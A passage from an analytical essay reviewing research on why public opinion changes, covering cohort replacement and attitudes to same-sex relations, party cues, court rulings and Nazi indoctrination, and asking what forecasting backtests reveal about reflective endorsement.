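| 1973–1991 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| 1991–2002 | +4.9 | +9.6 |
| 2002–2018 | +8.2 | +21.0 |
| 1973–2018 | +17.4 | +27.2 |

The last row comes from a separate regression, so it differs slightly from the sum of the others. The two components also only approximate the total rise of about 47 points. The paper's text gives 37.0, apparently a slip, since its own percentages imply 47. Before 1991, more accepting cohorts were already replacing less accepting ones, but people within each cohort were becoming less accepting at almost the same rate, so the average hardly moved.

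Studies of support for same-sex marriage, a separate question, reach a similar conclusion. The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach attributed only about a third of the rise to cohort replacement. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which covers 13,483 adults surveyed between 1988 and 2018, also attributes most of the rise to changes that affected people of all ages. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* reports that support rose even among people born between 1928 and 1945, from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013.

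The method cannot separate any effect of ageing on people's views from either component of these estimates. The estimate for cohort replacement also depends heavily on what else the researchers hold constant. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for characteristics such as education, religious attendance and political views, the effect of cohort replacement over the whole period shrank by 46%, while the change within cohorts barely changed. Much of the gap between generations is therefore associated with differences in schooling, religion and politics. More schooling may have led younger people to think harder about the question, or it may only have put them among people with different views.

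Cohort replacement is fairly easy to forecast in a backtest, because it requires only the age gap in opinion and some knowledge of how long people live. Changes in adults' answers are harder to forecast. A forecaster in 1991 who projected cohort replacement at the rate of the previous 18 years would have predicted a rise of about seven points by 2018. The actual rise was more than 40 points, mainly because adults changed their answers.

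### Whether individuals change for good

The GSS usually surveys different people each time, so it can show that a cohort changed, but not which members changed or whether their changes lasted. Between 2006 and 2014 it also ran panels, in which the same people answered three times, two years apart. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) used these panels to compare two accounts of how people answer surveys.

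On the first account, which they call active updating, a person starts from her last answer and adjusts it, and the adjustment becomes her new starting point. On the second, settled dispositions, she has a stable tendency that she formed early in life. Her answers fluctuate around it, but the fluctuations leave no trace. If she updates, her second answer should predict her third better than her first answer does. If she is settled, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate

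expected third answer = *α* + *β*[*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer],

where *α* is a constant and *β* measures how predictable people are overall. A *φ* of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 indicate updating.

They illustrate the test with a question on whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have kept the new answer in the third interview, since the unusual answer could as easily have been the first as the second. The actual number was 147, which leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, with evidence of a lasting change.

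Kiley and Vaisey did not find lasting change in more than 5% of respondents on any of the 183 questions they examined, and on 75 they found no evidence of updating. By contrast, all six questions on gay rights showed updating, and the one on same-sex marriage ranked highest in its group. Support for legalising marijuana also rose steeply in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating there and attribute the rise mainly to cohort replacement.

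Kiley and Vaisey use "updating" for any lasting change of opinion, whether or not the person received new or better information, so this finding alone doesn't show that Americans thought again about gay people. The question with the most updating was about confidence in the executive branch of government, where the presidency had changed hands. Kiley and Vaisey had predicted the result for gay rights from a shift among political leaders. Democrats, including Barack Obama, came out in favour of same-sex marriage during the period, and some Republican leaders did too. The result fits that explanation and several others, since the issue was also in the news, in the courts and in many people's families.

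Their method misses any change that moves everybody by the same amount, because the constant absorbs it. It can also exaggerate change, because a few people who changed a lot could raise *φ* for the whole sample. The three interviews span only four years, which is a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer panels and allows for more lasting change after the early years, for instance after major life transitions.

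### AIDS, coming out and the election of 1992

Scholars know a good deal about who supports same-sex marriage but, as Lee and Mutz (2018) point out, have little evidence about what changed people's views. In *Coming Out in America*, Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2019) tried to explain how approval of same-sex relations began to rise. They observe that it jumped between the 1991 and 1993 surveys. A statistical test places the break in the series at 1992, and British answers to the same question show no jump at that time.

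Their explanation begins with the AIDS epidemic, which made it harder for gay men to hide their lives and gave them less reason to. As more people came out, others found it easier to do so, and a large political movement formed. The share of Americans who said they had a gay friend or acquaintance rose from about 26% in the mid-1980s to 47% in 1994. Politicians began to compete for the movement's votes and money. In 1992, all five leading Democratic presidential contenders backed ending the ban on gay people in the military, while the Republican platform defended it. The three main television networks broadcast 105 evening news stories about gay people in 1993, more than half of them on the military ban.

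To test the explanation, the economists sorted 32 states by the number of AIDS cases per 100,000 residents up to the end of 1992, and checked whether approval rose more where the rate was high. They counted both "not wrong at all" and "sometimes wrong" as approval. In states with low rates, approval rose from 15.7% in the 1970s to 26.6% in the years after the 1992 election. In states with high rates, it rose by 5.5 points more, or about 50% more. The gap between the two groups had not widened in the 1980s, when the epidemic was spreading but the parties had not yet taken up the issue.

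The comparison supports part of the explanation. States with high AIDS rates also had more gay residents, more activism and probably a more open local culture. The economists use the AIDS rate to stand for all of these, so we cannot tell from it which of them mattered. Their design also explains only why approval rose more in some states than in others, not the 11-point rise that occurred even where AIDS was rare.

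High-rate states were already more accepting in the 1970s, so they may simply have been more liberal places where opinion would have moved faster anyway. The economists found that state differences in 1970s attitudes to premarital sex and pornography accounted for the early gap, but controlling for these did not remove the later effect. The effect appears only among women, at about eight points, which is harder to explain. *Coming out in America* (Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo, 2025), the published version, puts more emphasis on the military debate and measures exposure to gay people in several ways, with the same general result.

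The military debate gave the public arguments for each side and showed voters where their party's leaders stood. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the gap in approval between Democrats and Republicans widened by 16 points. Voters may have followed their party, or they may have changed party over the issue. When Fernández and colleagues controlled for party identification, the additional rise in high-rate states shrank by only about 13%, so following a party does not seem to explain all of that additional rise.

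They also considered whether Americans had simply become more tolerant in general. In the 1970s, more than half thought a gay man should be free to, for example, give a speech in their town, but only about 20% approved of same-sex relations. Support for these freedoms then grew steadily, while approval of same-sex relations stayed flat before jumping. Evidently, many people accepted an argument for free speech without concluding that same-sex relations were acceptable. Other arguments, such as those about harm and fairness, may still have changed people's minds, and some researchers credit them with the rise in approval.

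### Contact and television

The experience of knowing a gay person can give someone a reason to change their mind, or can change it in some other way. The Society Pages reports that in a 2013 Pew poll of people who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage, about a third said they had done so because they knew someone gay, and a quarter said they had become older or more open, or had thought about it more. But people sometimes misjudge what changed their opinions, and someone who had followed a party leader would be unlikely to tell a pollster so.

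The correlation between contact and acceptance probably overstates the effect of contact, because gay people have reason to come out first to those who seem sympathetic. The same problem affects Fernández and colleagues' finding that only women responded to the local AIDS rate. Women were more likely than men to report having a gay friend before the debate of 1992, which might explain the finding, but they may have had those friends because they were already more accepting.

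If contact does change opinion, it may do so by correcting false beliefs. The activist Robert Eichberg, whom Fernández and colleagues quote, said in 1993 that most people wrongly thought they knew nobody gay, and that coming out would "disabuse them of their fears and stereotypes". For example, a woman who thinks that gay men are rare and a danger to children might learn that a colleague she has trusted for ten years is gay, and give up her old belief because it conflicts with something she knows well. Contact that corrects a false belief in this way is a reflective cause of opinion change. A reliable survey could have taught her the same thing if she had trusted it.

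The other possibility is that the woman's answer changed only because she likes her colleague. Fernández and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeremiah Garretson, who argues that contact changed people's emotions towards gay people, a process he calls affective liberalization. The woman no longer wants to condemn her colleague, so she stops saying that what he does is wrong, but her beliefs about gay people and about morality may not have changed. If she would have become just as lenient about tax fraud on learning that he cheated on his taxes, her leniency has little to do with whether same-sex relations are wrong.

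The two explanations lead to different predictions. If contact changes attitudes by correcting false beliefs, it should have the most effect on people whose beliefs were furthest from the truth, and a dull or irritating gay colleague should correct the belief that gay people are rare just as effectively as a charming one. If contact changes attitudes because people come to like the gay people they meet, charm should matter a great deal and prior knowledge very little. None of the studies described here measured these differences.

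Even a good measurement would leave some cases unresolved. Many people who answered "always wrong" objected on religious grounds, and meeting a gay colleague is no evidence about what scripture forbids. But the woman might notice that her principle requires her to condemn a life in which she sees no harm, and begin to doubt the principle. Philosophers often test principles against judgements about particular cases in this way. Liking her colleague may have produced her judgement that his life is harmless, or may only have made her pay attention to him for long enough to form it.

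Television gave people who knew nobody gay a kind of contact with gay people. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention gay characters in the comedies Roseanne and Friends, and the comedian Ellen DeGeneres, who came out in 1997. They do not test whether any of these changed opinion, and they say their analysis cannot isolate causes. DeGeneres came out several years after approval jumped, so she may have helped sustain the rise but could not have started it. A fictional character is also weaker evidence about gay people than a colleague is, because writers decide how likeable the character will be. A viewer who concludes from a comedy that gay people are harmless is right, but a hostile scriptwriter could have led him to the opposite belief in the same way.

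### Obama's endorsement and the Supreme Court

President Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in May 2012. A president's endorsement is a clear example of an elite cue, though he may also give his reasons. Kiley and Vaisey count Obama's endorsement among the changes in elite opinion that could explain their result, but they do not estimate its separate effect. The endorsement came too late to explain much of the earlier rise in support. GSS figures in Demo Memo (2013) show support for same-sex marriage rising from 31% in 2004 to 46% in 2010 and 49% in 2012.

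The evidence on the Supreme Court's influence is better. In June 2015 the Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry nationwide. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the ruling's influence on people's own attitudes and on perceived norms, meaning what people believe, correctly or not, that most others think or approve of.

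In their first study, an experiment run before the ruling, more than 1,600 people read a news article about the coming case, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read that the Court was likely to rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read that it was unlikely to. The first group thought other Americans were more supportive, and became more supportive themselves.

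In the second study, Tankard and Paluck questioned 1,063 people five times before and after the real decision. This time the perceived norm changed, but personal attitudes did not. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the research team, adds that perceived support rose among both liberals and conservatives, and that the jump was twice the growth in personal support over the previous 15 years. Lee and Mutz report growth of 19 points in Pew's polls between 2001 and 2015, so the jump would have been about 38 points, which is hard to accept unless the two figures use different scales.

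So a court can change what people believe themselves as well as what they think others believe, as it did in the experiment. The real ruling differed from the article in that by 2015 many people had already made up their minds, most had probably expected the decision, and they heard about it along with the angry reactions of its opponents. Five months may also be too short for a new perceived norm to influence people's own views.

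Changes in opposite directions can also average out to zero. Eric Hehman, a psychologist at McGill University, and his colleagues studied anti-gay bias across the states. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* reports that bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own legislation. The news site Inverse reports that in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage before the federal ruling, bias had been falling but rose afterwards. States that legislate early differ in many other ways from those that do not, so these patterns are weaker evidence than the experiment.

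The experiment bears most directly on reflection, because those who changed their attitudes had learned from its article only what the Court would probably do. Trust in experts does little to justify the change, because the judges are experts in constitutional law, not in whether same-sex relationships deserve approval. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) describes a trusted institution's ruling as a signal of where public opinion stands and where it is heading. If people took it that way, those who changed their own view were following public opinion, or what they believed it to be.

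### Forecasting the rise from 1991

If a model trained on data up to 1991 had correctly predicted 62% for 2021, the forecast would have been remarkable, because extending the earlier trend or calculating who would die could not have produced that figure. The model would have had to predict that many adults would change their minds.

A model could have predicted this change in more than one way. One model might have based its forecast on the fact that the usual objections to same-sex relations depended on false beliefs, which people would give up once gay people became visible. Another might have had no information about the objections and extrapolated from earlier movements, in which an organised minority became useful to one party, that party's voters came to support it, courts followed, and people started to think that everyone else agreed. Both would have predicted 62% and received the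 same score.

More detailed predictions would show how well a model represents the causes of opinion change. Researchers could ask it to predict the jump in 1992, the larger rise where AIDS was common, and the change in perceived norms after the ruling. If it got all of these right, they could rely on it to estimate what would have happened without the election or the ruling. They would still have to decide which causes count as reflective, and that would be difficult for contact with gay people even if they fully understood how it changes opinions.

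The later fall in acceptance slightly suggests that some of the rise depended on signals, since people who have learned that a stereotype is false don't usually forget it when the political mood changes. But even if signals produced most of the rise, they could have moved opinion toward what people would endorse on reflection. Whether they did depends on the merits of the arguments about same-sex relations. Someone who finds the arguments against same-sex relations weak could have found them just as weak in 1973, when only one American in eight agreed.

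## Voters who follow their party's leaders

The effect of Obama's endorsement of same-sex marriage is hard to isolate because so much else was changing at the time. Political scientists have better evidence about elite cues on other issues, including some where a party reversed its position very quickly. Their theory of how leaders' messages shape public opinion is also specific enough to produce forecasts.

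### Zaller's model

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller, 1992) explains how people turn political information from leaders and the mass media into preferences. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) calls this the most influential theory of opinion formation. RAS stands for receive, accept and sample. People receive and accept "considerations", which Zaller defines as any reasons that might lead someone to take a side on a political issue.

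A person is more likely to receive a message if she follows politics closely or if the message is repeated often and loudly. She then accepts or rejects it. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a Masaryk University course handout, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Someone who doesn't know which party wants a tariff can't reject the case for it out of party loyalty. People answer a pollster by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment, as an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

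Suppose Democratic leaders issue ten messages in favour of a policy and Republican leaders issue ten against it. An attentive Democrat receives eight from each side. She accepts all eight from her own party and only two from the other. If she answers a pollster based on whichever accepted message comes to mind first, she has an 80% chance of supporting the policy. An inattentive Democrat receives two messages from each side and accepts them all, because he doesn't notice where they come from. Answering the same way, he has a 50% chance of supporting the policy.

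Now suppose the Democratic leaders split evenly while the Republicans remain opposed. Once the new messages have replaced the old ones, the results are as follows.

| Democratic voter | Leaders united in favour | Leaders evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 8 for, 2 against: 80% support | 4 for, 6 against: 40% support |
| Inattentive | 2 for, 2 against: 50% support | 1 for, 3 against: 25% support |

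Support has halved in both groups. To predict this, a forecaster needs to know how many messages each party's leaders send, which party each voter supports and how closely the voter pays attention. The prediction doesn't depend on the content of the policy. It would be the same whether the considerations were excellent arguments or terrible ones, and whether the leaders split because of new evidence or a personal feud.

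In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller still considers the model sound, but he thinks his book overemphasized the survey answers that leaders induce. He thinks it paid too little attention to opinions that leaders can't easily shape and that citizens may be unable to express to a pollster. This complicates backtests on survey answers, which may miss those opinions.

The messages also come from more sources than they did in 1992. In *Popularity or Partisanship*, Arceneaux (2025) points out that social media users have to sort through signs of a post's popularity as well as its partisan source, and that teenagers see more diverse messages there than older generations saw in traditional media. Anyone applying Zaller's model today would need data on many more sources than the leaders of two parties.

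### Evidence that voters follow

A voter who agrees with her candidate about pensions may have chosen him for that reason, or may have taken the opinion from him. Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* uses panel surveys to examine which is more common. A voter's earlier opinion on pensions should predict a later change in her support for the candidate if voters choose candidates for their policies, while her earlier support for him should predict a later change in her opinion if voters adopt their candidates' views.

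Lenz found that voters often follow their party's leaders and seldom choose candidates based on policy. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a university article on his book, says that prominent campaign debates, such as those on Social Security and health care, rarely seemed to matter to voters, who judged candidates on performance instead.

But politicians usually argue for the positions they take. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, object that panels like Lenz's can't distinguish voters who were convinced by the arguments from voters who simply deferred. They mention an earlier study of the Carter–Ford debates, which found that viewers tended to adopt their favoured candidate's position on unemployment insurance. A Democrat who did so might have been persuaded by Carter's case, or might only have learned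 where Carter stood.

Broockman and Butler worked with eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state, who sent their constituents official letters with randomly chosen content. In the letters, the legislators stated positions that the recipients had not shared in an earlier survey. In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to about half of 1,146 voters and sent nothing to the rest. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers reached 395 of the 1,146 again. Those who had been sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator on the issue than those who had not.

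In the second experiment, the other seven legislators wrote letters on 17 issues, including the minimum wage and school vouchers. One version of each letter took no position. Another stated a position with hardly any justification, for example that a state pension plan would improve residents' lives. The longest version gave real arguments, such as the success of the existing fund for public employees and the number of Americans with no retirement savings.

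Compared with the letter that took no position, the brief statement moved voters by 0.039 and the full argument by 0.022 on a scale from 0 (disagreement) to 1 (agreement). The difference between the two could be due to chance, so arguing probably did no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Voters also did not think less of a legislator for taking a position they had opposed.

Some recipients may have skipped the arguments. Broockman and Butler consider this compatible with deference, since a voter who changes her mind without reading the reasons has not relied on them. But it means the experiment can't show how persuasive attentive readers would have found the arguments. The effects are also modest, and only 41% of those surveyed at the start of the second experiment took part again.

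Loyalty to a leader and loyalty to an ideology are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same answer. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) separated them by using Donald Trump's policy statements, some of which were liberal and others conservative. They told some respondents about a liberal position he had taken and others about a conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who knew little about politics, and people who called themselves conservatives were among the most likely to follow him in either direction. Conservatives who cared mainly about conservative policy should have resisted the liberal statements.

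In all these experiments, researchers arranged the cues. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) studied two real reversals by Danish parties in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*. After the financial crisis, they guessed that parties would have to cut welfare, and began asking a panel of citizens about possible cuts before any party had proposed them. The governing Liberal Party then cut the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two, with support from the Danish People's Party. Later, the prime minister called for abolishing a popular early retirement scheme in his New Year's speech.

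Average support for the benefit cut among the two parties' voters rose from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. Support for abolishing early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87. Voters of other parties, who had lived through the same crisis and heard the same news, kept their opinions. Because the same people answered each time, these increases can't have come from supporters of the cuts joining the parties.

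Slothuus and Bisgaard say that the parties turned some opponents of the cuts into supporters, though on average the parties' voters already leaned towards both cuts before the announcements. The study is strong evidence that a party can change its voters' opinions on matters that affect their own income. But it has the same limitation as Lenz's panels, because the parties explained their new positions as well as announcing them.

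Voters follow their party's leaders only up to a point. In *Party over Pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard studied a Danish pay dispute in which major parties opposed the interests of public employees. Party cues moved opinion at least as much as in earlier research, but did not lead people to go against their own interests. Slothuus had found in *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?* that a party could shift its supporters' opinions by changing how it presented an issue, but that even strong partisans did not follow it uncritically.

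### Private immorality and public office

Unemployment benefit is partly a technical matter, so most people have to rely on someone else's view of it. The polling organisation PRRI has asked whether an elected official who commits an immoral act in private life can still behave ethically in public life, which is closer to a question of moral principle. Agreement among white evangelical Protestants rose from 30% in 2011 to 72% in October 2016 (PRRI/Brookings 2016), shortly before 81% of white evangelical voters supported Trump. The table adds figures by party from Brookings' *Has Trump caused white evangelicals to change their tune on morality?* and later figures from PRRI's *The Diminishing Importance of Personal Morality in Politics, 2011-2020*.

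| Group | 2011 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White evangelical Protestants | 30% | 72% | 68% |
| White mainline Protestants | 38% | 60% | 63% |
| No religious affiliation | 63% | 60% | 53% |
| Republicans | 36% | 70% | 71% |
| Democrats | 49% | 61% | 47% |
| All Americans | 44% | 61% | 57% |

The 2016 survey reached only 1,005 people (PRRI 2016). If a sixth of them were white evangelicals, the margin of error on the 72% would be about seven points, far too small to explain a 42-point rise. PRRI questioned different people each time, so some of the change could reflect who called themselves evangelical, but the group's membership would have had to change drastically in five years to explain the whole rise.

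Evangelicals might have had reasons for changing their answer. Al Mohler, the president of a Southern Baptist seminary, said on a podcast in 2022 that Christian voters should give priority to the sanctity of life and the integrity of marriage. That is a reason to vote for an immoral candidate who will appoint the right judges, but not to believe that he will behave ethically in office, which is what PRRI asked about. Evangelicals also could not have learned this from Trump's conduct in office, because he had not held any office by October 2016.

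A better explanation is that many evangelicals had already decided to support Trump and didn't need a leader to tell them to drop the old principle once it became inconvenient. Campbell (2020), in *The Perils of Politicized Religion*, treats the change as a case of politics shaping religious views.

Campbell and fellow political scientist Geoffrey Layman tested this in a 2018 survey by randomly varying a question's wording. One version first mentioned Trump's supporters, another Bill Clinton's, and a third neither. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that 6% of white evangelicals said a privately immoral official could not be ethical in public life when the question mentioned Trump, and 27% when it mentioned Clinton. When it mentioned neither, the figure was 16.5%, according to The Christian Post's *How has President Trump changed white Christians' views of morality?*. Among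 Catholics, the gap between the Trump and Clinton versions was only five points.

At least some evangelicals seem to have answered a question about a general principle by considering whether they liked a particular politician. An evangelical could defend the difference by saying that Clinton had his affair while he was president and lied about it under oath, so his private conduct was perhaps more relevant to his office. But Catholics knew this too and hardly distinguished between the two men.

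The new answer could still be right. Most Americans without a religion already agreed in 2011 that private immorality need not corrupt public conduct, and they may have had good grounds. But the randomised test gives some reason to doubt that evangelicals would endorse that view on reflection, since few people would keep a principle they applied only to their opponents.

### Party cues as a shortcut

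Nobody has time to study every bill, so trusting a party can be as reasonable as trusting an epidemiologist, if the voter shares the party's values and knows its specialists have read the pension figures. Broockman and Butler trace this idea to Edmund Burke, who thought representatives should use their own judgement. Slothuus also thinks the Danish voters were learning from their parties rather than following them blindly.

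The Danish case fits this defence fairly well. Public finances had deteriorated, so a party had a reason to abandon a benefit it used to support, and a voter who trusted it to weigh the costs had a reason to go along. The defence fits Barber and Pope's conservatives less well. If they trusted Trump because he shared their principles, a liberal statement from him should have weakened that trust. They might have supposed that a conservative would take a liberal position only for an unusually good reason, but that reading is generous, because they were equally ready to follow him when he took a conservative position.

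Whether people know they are using a shortcut also matters. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites work by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, who showed that group identity strongly influenced people's positions without their knowing it. People who deliberately rely on their party can stop when it proves unreliable, but those who believe they judged the policy on its merits have no reason to check. In *Are political parties able to influence public opinion*, Jensen discusses an experiment with Danish Social Democratic voters and argues that partisanship works as a social identity that enables people to adopt their party's opinions. If he is right, people may follow a party because they belong to it, whatever its record.

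Even so, partisans do respond to arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, describe a large survey experiment on 24 policy issues, with 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. Learning this influenced their attitudes (MIT Sloan, 2023), but the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded participants who were not told the leader's position. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the result in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and it held up under several further checks.

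Rand concludes in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that partisans treat a party leader's cue and an argument as separate pieces of evidence and combine them. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by five points and a leader's opposition lowers it by eight. Someone exposed to both ends up three points less supportive than before, but five points more supportive than if she had seen only the cue. A forecaster who looked only at the net change would conclude that the argument had failed.

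Broockman and Butler, by contrast, found no benefit from longer arguments, probably because the setting was different. People taking a survey usually read what is put in front of them, while people opening a letter from a state legislator may glance at it and throw it away. Tappin and his colleagues also presented the leaders' positions without the talking points that partisan media normally add. Their experiment shows that loyal partisans can still be moved by the other side's reasons. It didn't measure how often they hear those reasons, which Zaller's model suggests depends heavily on what leaders and the media choose to send.

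### Forecasting opinion from what leaders will say

A forecaster who had known the Danish prime minister's plans in 2010 could have predicted both shifts fairly well. He would have expected the governing parties' voters to move towards the cuts and other voters to stay where they were. If those parties had 40% of the electorate, a shift of 15 points among their voters would raise the national average by six points. He could have done this without knowing what the benefit cost or what would happen to people who lost it.

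Some of these effects don't show up in national averages. When two parties of similar size take opposite sides, their cues move their voters in opposite directions, and the average may hardly change. It changes more when only one party shifts its position, or when both shift in the same direction. In a backtest on national figures, knowledge of elite cues will therefore improve forecasts much more on some issues than on others, and the researchers can't tell which issues from the average alone.

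If leaders changed their positions because they had reflected well, voters who followed them without thinking would still end up closer to idealized endorsement. The tracking assumption would then depend on why leaders change their minds. Some respond to evidence, as the Danish government may have done, but leaders also want to win elections and keep coalitions together. Opinion might also move toward idealized endorsement in the long run if party cues reverse from one decade to the next while good arguments keep shifting opinion in the same direction. Tappin and his colleagues' result is compatible with this. But parties can hold a position for generations, and bad arguments persuade people too.

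As the question about immoral officials shows, a forecast of this kind may have little to do with the merits. Suppose that a model's inputs in 2011 had included the facts that the Republicans would nominate a man with Trump's past and that most white evangelicals would vote for him. A model that was good at predicting the effects of party loyalty could have forecast a sharp rise from 30%. If the inputs had instead said that the Democrats would nominate him, the same model would have predicted little change, or a fall. Both forecasts could be correct, but they can't both be estimates of what evangelicals would conclude on reflection about private immorality, because the inputs differ only in which party chose the candidate.

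## Propaganda in Nazi Germany and radio in Rwanda

White evangelicals may have been right in 2016 that a privately immoral politician can behave ethically in office, even if party loyalty led them to say so. Hardly anyone would similarly defend the antisemitism that the Nazis taught in the 1930s, or the hatred that Rwandan radio broadcast before and during the genocide of 1994. In both countries, people in power used mass media to turn the population against a minority, and economists have estimated the effect. Because almost everyone agrees that reflection would not have led people to these views, the shifts in opinion could also help test what a forecasting model has learned.

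### German radio before and after Hitler's appointment

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democratic government broadcast political news that favoured its own side. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and radio then carried pro-Nazi propaganda until the election of 5 March. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that before Hitler's appointment, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. The effect reversed during the campaign that followed.

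Comparing listeners with non-listeners could have been misleading, because people who bought radios probably differed from their neighbours in income and politics. The economists relied partly on radio signal strength, which does not depend on a household's politics. Danning (2018) notes in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that the economists also used local subscription rates to check how strong a signal had to be before more people listened.

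Areas with a good signal may still have differed from the rest, for instance by being closer to a large city. But a lasting difference can't easily explain why radio first reduced support for the Nazis and then increased it. The obvious change was who controlled the broadcasts. Some listeners may have turned against the Nazis for good reasons, because they learned something true about them from the Weimar news. A forecaster could have predicted both effects from who would control the broadcasts, without knowing whether listeners had good reasons for changing their minds.

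Listeners did not accept everything they heard. According to Danning's summary of the German results, Nazi broadcasts led more people in areas with a history of antisemitism to denounce Jews to the authorities and to send antisemitic letters to the newspaper Der Stürmer. Where antisemitism had been rare, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. This fits Zaller's model, in which people reject messages that conflict with their existing leanings. These results are weak evidence of reflection, since people in the more tolerant towns may have inherited their leanings in the same way as everyone else.

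### Germans who grew up under the regime

Propaganda might change what people do under a dictatorship without changing what they believe after the dictatorship ends. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in the 1996 and 2006 waves of Germany's general social survey. They used seven questions about Jews, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most antisemitic. They classified respondents as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 to three of the questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

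About 4% of all respondents met this definition, but about 10% of those born in the 1930s did. The following estimates adjust for sex, education, region and several other characteristics.

| Group | Compared with | Committed antisemites | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1930–1939 | Everyone else | +5.8 points | +0.35 |
| Born 1930–1939 | Others born before 1950 | +3.9 points | +0.20 |
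| Born 1920–1939 | Everyone else | +4.4 points | +0.37 |

Outside the 1930s cohort, 3.6% were committed antisemites, so the first estimate implies a share of about 9.4% within it.

The first row alone proves little, because older Germans are more antisemitic in general. The better evidence is that people born in the 1930s were more than twice as likely to be committed antisemites as those born in the decade before or after. Age can't explain this, because the people born in the 1920s were older still. But the 1920s cohort is also a problem for the study, since its members spent some of their youth under the Nazis too. They had worse average scores, and the women included more committed antisemites, but the men did not. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. In support, they show that fewer men of this cohort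 survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, and comparing cohorts can't separate the effects of these experiences from the effects of what the children were taught. Voigtländer and Voth find further evidence in elections between 1890 and 1912, when several parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme stood for parliament and won over 40% of the vote in some districts. They estimate that being born in the 1930s adds 4.3 points to the share of committed antisemites in places where these parties won no votes, and 8.3 points where they averaged 10%. It is hard to see why bombing would make people more hostile to Jews in the places where their grandparents had voted for antisemites, unless parents there blamed Jews for the war. A simpler explanation is that the teaching built on prejudices the children already met at home.

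The economists think that schools and the Hitler Youth caused most of the rise in antisemitism among children of the period. The Hitler Youth's training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Because every German child attended these schools, the economists had no untaught group for comparison and reached their conclusion by elimination. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head varied from town to town, but none of the three predicted how much more antisemitic the children became.

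This is consistent with the results of Adena and colleagues, who studied what people did at the time, such as voting and denouncing Jews, while Voigtländer and Voth measured beliefs that people still held half a century later. Radio may have changed adults' behaviour but added little to what children were already hearing in class every day.

The effect also outlasted the generation that attended those classes. In towns where the 1930s cohort included unusually many extremists, antisemitism was more common even among people born after 1975, and the old election results did not fully explain this. This moral change began with compulsory lessons in racial hatred and lasted sixty years, which makes it a difficult case for the suggestion by Wei Dai's critics that lasting moral changes are less likely to be fashions.

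### A successful forecast from 1933

Suppose that a forecaster in early 1933 had known that the Nazis would control the schools and the radio for twelve years. She could have used election results from before 1914 to predict that young Germans would become more antisemitic, and in which towns they would change most. Her forecast would have been very accurate, but it would have had the direction of change wrong as an estimate of what Germans would have endorsed on reflection.

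In the earlier formula, *q* is zero for changes like this one, so accuracy about endorsement is 1 − *a*. A forecaster who was right about 90% of such changes would be right about endorsement only 10% of the time. Testing her on more places would not reveal the problem. Voigtländer and Voth had data on 264 towns and cities, but correct predictions in all of them would show only that she understood indoctrination.

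The result depends on when the backtest ends. Later generations in the survey are generally less antisemitic, so a forecaster asked in 1933 about Germans born in the 1970s should have predicted a fall in antisemitism. Long backtests still aren't safe, because that fall probably depended on Germany losing the war and being occupied, after which new governments taught children something else. Had Germany won, the same schools would probably have gone on teaching antisemitism, and a long backtest would have rewarded forecasters who predicted that the teaching would work.

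### Hate radio in Rwanda

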